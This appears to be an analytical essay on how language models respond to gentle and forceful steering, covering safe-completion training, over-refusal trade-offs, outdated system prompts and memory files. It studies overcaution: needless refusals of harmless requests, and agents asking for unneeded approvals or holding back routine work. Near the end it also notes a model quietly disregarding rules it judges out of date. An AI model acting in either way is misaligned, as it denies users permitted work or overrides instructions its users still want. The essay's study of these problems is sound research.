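OpenAI used to train its models to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this went wrong. Two prompts asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". This small change in tone had a very large effect, so the model was sensitive to wording but responded to the wrong part of it.

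The replacement, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. One model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h·s

Suppose a user asks about something that could be dangerous in full detail. Complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative can also earn a good reward. Penalties are graded for both unsafe and unhelpful answers. Minor violations lose less reward than severe ones, and a needless refusal of a harmless request loses nearly all reward.

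Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers also scored higher for helpfulness than the other model's on a scale from 1 to 4, by more than a point on malicious prompts and by a small but significant amount on the rest. Human reviewers, who did not know which model was which, found its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of its answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

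OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, whose reasoning version was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

The result counts against the idea that the amount of correction determines how unhelpful a model becomes, because the amount was the same. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the gain on harmless prompts, where over-refusal happens, was small. The largest gain was on malicious prompts, where the new model replaced bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. The team also didn't test whether a clarification worked better on the new model.

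### Refusals in 2026

Developers now report that their leading models rarely over-refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful with legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats. Improvement on both suggests that the model is better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, since a change in caution alone would improve one at the expense of the other. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and usually responds safely to harmful requests.

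Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that the underlying model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Many needless refusals now come from classifiers, separate systems that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, so these refusals aren't evidence of whether training has made the model itself less responsive. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers a "wider safety margin" because the model is more capable, and it expects them to block some harmless work. They still make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. *Behold Mythos!* explains that a flagged request to Fable 5 can go to a less capable model instead of being refused. OpenAI similarly lets users retry blocked prompts on weaker models.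 It reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, at some inconvenience to ordinary users.

### The price of caution

Developers can reply that some over-refusal is worth accepting to prevent serious harm. Röttger and colleagues agree, even though they designed XSTest to expose over-refusal. One helpful answer about building a weapon could be disastrous, while a needless refusal is annoying but usually harmless.

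How good this reply is depends partly on how many more harmless requests the model refuses for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless lookalikes. Raising its refusal rate from 95% to 99% on the harmful requests and from 10% to 25% on the harmless ones would stop 4 more harmful requests and refuse 1,500 more harmless ones, or 375 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be acceptable for questions about biological weapons but excessive for questions about picking locks. Developers also may not need to make the same tradeoff for every user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk.

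The reply justifies caution, but not failing to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, and its refusal rate on 10,000 harmless requests rises from 25% to 45%, it turns away another 2,000 harmless requests without stopping any more harmful ones.

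## Forceful prompts and repeated correction in use

When a model ignores a mild request or refuses a harmless one, the user often tries again in stronger words. Companies that build products on a model do the same in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation, which can accumulate many capitalized words over the months. A rider whose horse stops responding may similarly pull harder and then buy a harsher bit. Riders explain the horse's behaviour as habituation, which can't happen to a model in ordinary use.

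### What builds up in a conversation

A deployed model's weights are frozen, so only the text in its context can change how it responds, and shouting from users in other conversations has no effect. Thirty earlier complaints influence its response to the next one only if they are still in the context, whereas thirty jerks of the board under a snail slightly change the snail itself.

While they are there, they may matter a good deal. The response curve needs one more term to allow for this:

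P = σ(a + b·s + h)

Here h is the combined effect of everything else in the context. Suppose a user wants short answers, and each long answer already in the conversation lowers the log-odds of a short one by 0.5, because the model tends to continue in the same style. After four long answers, h is −2. For the baseline model used earlier, the chance of a short answer changes as follows.

| Conversation | Gentle | Plain | Forceful |
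|---|---|---|---|
| New | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| After four long answers | 18% | 50% | 95% |

Light cues again fail first, as they do with a hard-mouthed horse, but the model itself is unchanged and a new conversation restores the first row. The figures are invented, and h could just as well be positive. Four complaints about length are good evidence that the user cares about length, so a very mild hint might then be enough.

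Besides complaints, a context can accumulate contradictory rules, the model's own failed attempts, and notes the software saved from earlier sessions. Normally, only the notes remain after the conversation ends.

### Prompts written for an earlier model

The capitals in system prompts were often a reasonable response to a real fault. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use Claude, discusses prompts written for models that used tools (programs the model can run, such as a web search) too seldom. Developers would write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." and the model would use it more often. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so the same wording may make them use tools unnecessarily. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead, deleting lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", and toning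 down instructions that urged earlier models to be more thorough.

The response curve shows how a prompt that is sensible for an older model can be a bad one for a newer model. Suppose an instruction to use a tool raises the log-odds of using it whether or not the tool would help. Without the instruction, the log-odds are −1 when the tool would help and −7 when it wouldn't. A plain instruction has strength 2 and a forceful one has strength 4. Each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds in the older model and 2 in the newer one.

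| Model and wording | Uses the tool when it would help | Uses it when it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Older, plain | 73% | 0.7% |
| Older, forceful | 95% | 5% |
| Newer, plain | 95% | 5% |
| Newer, forceful | 99.9% | 73% |

The developer prompting the older model was right to use a forceful instruction. With the newer model, a plain instruction does what the forceful one used to do, and the forceful one now causes needless tool use nearly three-quarters of the time.

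Anthropic describes a more responsive model overshooting, which is nearly the opposite of a model becoming less responsive to gentle steering. The advice also compares different models, so it doesn't show how forceful prompts affect any one model over time. Anthropic publishes no figures with the advice, but it sees how its models behave across a great many prompts, and the change it reports is some evidence against premise 3, that heavier correction raises the strength of instruction a model needs. Newer models have generally had more training after the first stage, and these needed less force, though they also differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

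Other instructions written for earlier models can cause similar problems with newer ones. Anthropic's guide still uses capitals, such as "DO NOT" and "NEVER", in a long passage it offers developers to discourage bullet points. But it warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, and that such a passage can remove structure that the content needs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that lines developers wrote to quieten chattier models can suppress the newer model's progress updates, and advises removing those lines before adding anything.

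Anthropic seems to have relaxed its own prompts too. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked system prompts for two versions of the Claude chatbot. The older prompt apparently ruled out bullets and numbered lists in reports and explanations unless the user asked for them. The newer one allows lists when the content is complicated enough for them to help. Both prompts contain one absolute rule, that Claude never uses bullet points when declining a task. The stated reason is that the extra care softens the blow.

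Anthropic usually suggests giving a reason instead of using emphasis. In place of "NEVER use ellipses", its guide suggests explaining that text-to-speech software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The explanation is calmer and also contains more information. A model can infer from it that it should probably avoid arrows and emoticons too, which it couldn't infer from the original rule, however emphatic. If the explanation works better, that result alone doesn't show whether the reason or the milder tone helped.

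Newer models also seem to need less detail. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that a short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. The sample instruction is about 90 words, so this is evidence more about plain, general instructions than about hints.

### Hints that a literal model misses

Anthropic's guidance does describe one case where mild wording fails. If a user asks Claude "can you suggest some changes" to a piece of code, Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even though the user may have wanted it to make them. Anthropic links this to training for precise instruction following, and recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

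Claude's literal reading of a request for suggestions is weak evidence of a raised threshold. The reading is reasonable, and a model that rewrote the code whenever someone asked for ideas would annoy other users. A user who wants the change can also be more explicit without being more forceful, since "Change this function" has no capitals, threats or repetition. Still, a polite person who asks a colleague for suggestions might mean "please fix it", so a user could fairly complain that Claude no longer responds to hints. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case in which raters treat only plain requests as requests.

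Some behaviour hardly responds to wording. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that an instruction to answer directly didn't stop the model from thinking first at medium effort and above. Developers who want less thinking can lower the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. Reply length, by contrast, depends on the prompt and is barely affected by effort. A developer who knew about only one of these cases could misjudge how well the model responds to gentle steering.

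### Cutting Claude Code's instructions

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming assistant, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

The old prompt contained strong rules that were right most of the time. Under one of them, Claude was to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Earlier models wrote many incorrect comments, so the company accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as when complicated code needed a paragraph of explanation. Under the replacement, Claude is to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". This is more demanding than a ban because the model has to look at the surrounding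 code.

When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found several contradictory messages within single requests. For example, one message might ask for documentation "as appropriate" and another might say "DO NOT add comments". The contradictions arose because the system prompt, the user's request and skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) all entered the same context. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

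If a programmer adds "a comment or two might help here" to a request, but the context also contains "DO NOT add comments", the model may well leave the code without comments. The programmer sees a model that ignores gentle steering and may respond in capitals, perhaps saving the new rule in a file, where it conflicts with someone's next hint. This is the closest thing in ordinary use to the escalation that riders describe. But the escalation changes the prompt, not the model, so deleting the conflicting rule would restore the hint's effect at once.

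Emphasis may also become less informative when it is overused. Capitalizing 5 rules out of 50 marks those 5 as especially important, but capitalizing all 50 doesn't distinguish any of them. A model could then give an emphatic rule no more weight than a plain one because the capitals had become uninformative, even if the model itself were no less responsive. This is an inference from what capitals can convey, and Anthropic's account doesn't measure the effect.

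Long lists of rules cause another problem that is easy to mistake for dulling. If a model follows any single instruction 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all of 10 instructions 82% of the time, all of 50 instructions 36% of the time and all of 100 only 13% of the time. Someone who checks whether an answer meets every rule will see compliance fall sharply as rules are added, even though the model follows each rule as reliably as it would alone. To find out whether instructions interfere with each other, a researcher would have to measure compliance with one instruction alone, then with the same instruction among 50 others.

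Among other things, Anthropic cut repetition from its system prompt. The old prompt repeated points from the descriptions of individual tools because earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction twice, or were more likely to follow it near the end of the context. Newer models no longer needed this. Repetition helped the earlier models follow instructions, which is the opposite of what habituation would predict. Fu and colleagues' result with repeated constraints also counts against habituation, although the change of position may explain some of it.

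Anthropic moved some of the text counted in the 80% figure instead of discarding it. Detailed instructions on code review and on checking work went into separate skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and instructions about tools went into the tools' own descriptions. The evaluations also measured coding, and a model can write working code while ignoring a mild request about how to lay it out. The cuts may even have done no harm because the model had been ignoring those lines all along. The contradictions that Anthropic found make this less likely, because a model that ignored the rules would not have needed to think about how to reconcile them. The finding is good evidence that a leading model can work well without most of its standing instructions, but it gives no direct evidence about how the model responds to a hint, with or without them.

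### Requests that arrive in pieces

Prompts of this kind are in place before the conversation starts, whereas users correct a model after it has given an answer. The evidence on how models handle such correction is less favourable.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran large-scale simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models received each request either all at once or spread over several messages, as often happens when people work out what they want while they are talking. Performance was 39% lower on average when the request was spread over several messages. The models' best work suffered somewhat, but most of the loss was in reliability, so the same model on the same task might do well in one conversation and badly in the next. Models that took a wrong turn tended not to recover.

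This looks a little like a model that has stopped responding to steering after a wrong start. The later messages contained what the model needed, but they did not correct its answer. One plausible reason is that the early wrong answer stays in the context and the model keeps building on it.

The drop in performance over several turns does not seem to come from a lack of ability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports a method that considerably reduces it. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even leading models performed worse over several turns, and describes a training method that largely removed the problem in smaller ones. One copy of a model, the teacher, gets the complete request in one message, while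 another copy, the student, gets it in pieces, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from four families, reached between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

A model can only teach itself in this way if it could already do the task, so the conversation had interfered with an existing skill. The training is also another example of correction that makes models more responsive to what the user has written. It resembles the quick recovery of steerability in Dierking and colleagues' experiment.

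In all three studies, simulated users make incomplete requests and reveal the details gradually. A detail such as "it should also handle negative numbers" is neither gentle nor harsh, so the 39% measures how hard it is to pick up information late, not the effect of scolding. None of the three tests a gentle instruction after a run of harsh ones. Neither do the earlier experiments by Geng and colleagues or by Okamoto and colleagues, because they varied the force of wording within single prompts.

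### What repeated rejection leaves behind

When a user rejects four drafts, all four stay in the context. Anthropic's general guide describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's format, tone and structure, and notes that removing formatting marks from a prompt can reduce them in the answer. If the model's own drafts work in the same way, the conversation contains four detailed examples of what the user doesn't want, countered by four short complaints. The complaints may also give the model little information, since "not like that" rules out only one draft, while a specific request such as "about 80 words" rules out nearly all the alternatives.

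So a user might do better to rewrite the original request than to add a fifth complaint. In a chat window, this usually means starting again. Developers can find it harder to remove old text. When Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before replying, the developer's software sends a record of that thinking back with the next message, and Anthropic's system may return an error if anything earlier in the conversation has changed. Anthropic advises developers to change standing instructions only in new conversations, or otherwise to put the new instruction in the latest message. A developer may therefore not be able to simply delete an angry paragraph from a stored conversation, but can still add a later sentence withdrawing it.

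Mild prompts seem to work late in long sessions. Claude Fable 5 occasionally stops after announcing its next step, or pauses to ask for permission it doesn't need, and Anthropic reports that "continue" is enough to restart it. The model can also cut its work short or propose a new session when the software shows it a countdown of its remaining context. For developers who have to show the countdown, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to reassure the model that it has plenty of room. These are the company's practical notes on rare faults, and they don't include success rates.

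### Notes that outlast the conversation

Memory files are the closest thing a deployed model has to memory of earlier sessions. Claude Code, for example, loads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Users could once add a line to it by pressing a key. Claude now also saves memories on its own when they seem relevant to the user or the work.

A user can create a standing rule with a single sentence. Willison (2026), a programmer, asked Claude Code to use its judgement about handing coding tasks to a cheaper model, and the software saved the request as a memory file. His sentence had no capitals and wasn't a complaint, but an outburst could presumably become a standing rule just as easily. Suppose a user loses patience and writes "STOP ASKING ME QUESTIONS", and the software saves a note never to ask this user questions. Three weeks later the same user writes "check with me if anything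 looks odd", and the model receives that mild request along with an absolute rule against it. The note may not record that the rule came from a bad afternoon with a different task.

A rule saved to a file after harsh correction can have a lasting effect on how the model responds to gentle steering, which ordinary conversation can't produce. This effect differs from habituation in the ways that matter most to the comparison. It is limited to one user or one project, and the user can usually open the file and read the rule. Deleting the rule removes the effect completely, whereas a rider has no such way to undo the effect of harsh handling on a horse.

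In its advice on memory for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends recording both corrections and successful approaches, with the reason each mattered, updating existing notes instead of adding duplicates, and deleting notes that turn out to be wrong. Recording successes is probably more important than it looks. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) reads a file of only corrections before every task, it might reasonably conclude that it is safest to do very little. Recording the reasons helps the model see when a rule no longer applies.

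The company's guide to Claude Fable 5.2 lists a problem of this sort under the heading "Keep caution from piling up", where the symptoms include agents asking for approvals they don't need or holding back routine work. For some of the problems it covers, the guide proposes removing lines from the system prompt or from the notes and rules that agents carry. Caution accumulates enough to need an entry in the guide, but in the terms of the earlier sections this is closer to sensitisation than to habituation, because the agent reacts too much to possible risks. A user who writes "feel free to just go ahead" and gets another request for approval could still see the agent as unresponsive.

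Outdated instructions don't always do visible harm. *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes ten months of building a personal agent, during which rules about abandoned tools stayed in its files. After a switch to Claude Fable 5, everything seemed to work better, and the 85 faults were found only some weeks later, in a line-by-line reading of the files. Jozefiak thinks the strong model had been working around the outdated instructions. This is one person's account of one system, and nobody measured how the agent behaved before and after the clean-up. If this explanation is right, a model that quietly disregards a rule it judges to be out of date could also disregard one its user still wants. Anthropic similarly warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse.

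### One conversation, two ways

Suppose the owner of a bicycle workshop asks a chatbot to write text for her website's front page. The first draft is 180 words, and she wants about half that.

In the first version of the conversation, she writes that the text could maybe be a bit shorter and gets 165 words. She asks again and gets 150. She then writes, in capitals, that it must NEVER be this long, and gets 40 words that leave out the address. She decides this will do for now and mildly adds that the text could mention Saturday opening if there is room. The next draft is still 40 words and doesn't mention Saturdays. She gets the impression that the chatbot responds only to shouting.

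But the model may have weighed the request carefully. The context contains an absolute rule about length, and her last request applied only "if there is room", which the rule didn't leave. She never wrote that the length was now fine, so the strongest instruction in the context stayed in force after the model had obeyed it. A sentence such as "that's short enough now, and you can go up to 80 words" would probably have been enough to lift it.

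In the second version, she responds to the first draft by asking the model to keep the address and aim for about 80 words, because most visitors read the page on a phone. The model writes 85 words, and she approves the draft. She then makes the same mild request about Saturdays. This time the context includes a word count, the reason for it and an approved draft. The model can infer that one short sentence will still fit on a phone, so it adds one.

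Both outcomes are invented but plausible. The second conversation is more polite, but it also has a definite target, a reason, fewer failed drafts and a word of approval, and any of these could explain the difference.

Researchers could separate them by writing the conversations in advance, including the model's drafts, so that the model writes only the reply to the final hint. The drafts would then be identical wherever a comparison requires it. The table lists the most important comparisons.

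| History before the gentle hint | Compare with | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat of the same length | No history | The effect of a long context |
| Four long drafts with mild corrections | Unrelated chat | The effect of failed drafts and complaints |
| The same drafts with harsh corrections | Mild corrections | The effect of tone |
| Corrections that get steadily harsher | The same corrections in reverse order | The effect of escalation |
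| Harsh corrections, a good draft, then "that's right, thanks" | The same without the last message | The effect of release |

Each harsh correction should ask for exactly what its mild counterpart asks for, so that the two differ only in tone. The test of escalation also needs a few neutral messages before the hint. Otherwise one history would end with a harsh message and the other with a mild one, and the most recent message might matter more than the order of the rest. About 265 replies per condition would be enough to detect a fall in compliance from 62% to 50% in 80% of experiments, and collecting them would cost little by the standards of the field.

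After harsh demands for brevity, the hints should include requests for a shorter text, a longer one and a friendlier tone, as in the training experiment proposed earlier. If only the request for a longer text fails, the model is still following the earlier demands. If the hint for a shorter text works better than it would have at the start, the scolding has made the model more sensitive to requests for brevity, much as the seals came to flee from a faint sound that preceded a loud one. Only a failure of all three would resemble a horse that has gone dull. Even then, the same hints should work as well as before in a new conversation, and if they don't, experimenters should check the memory file.
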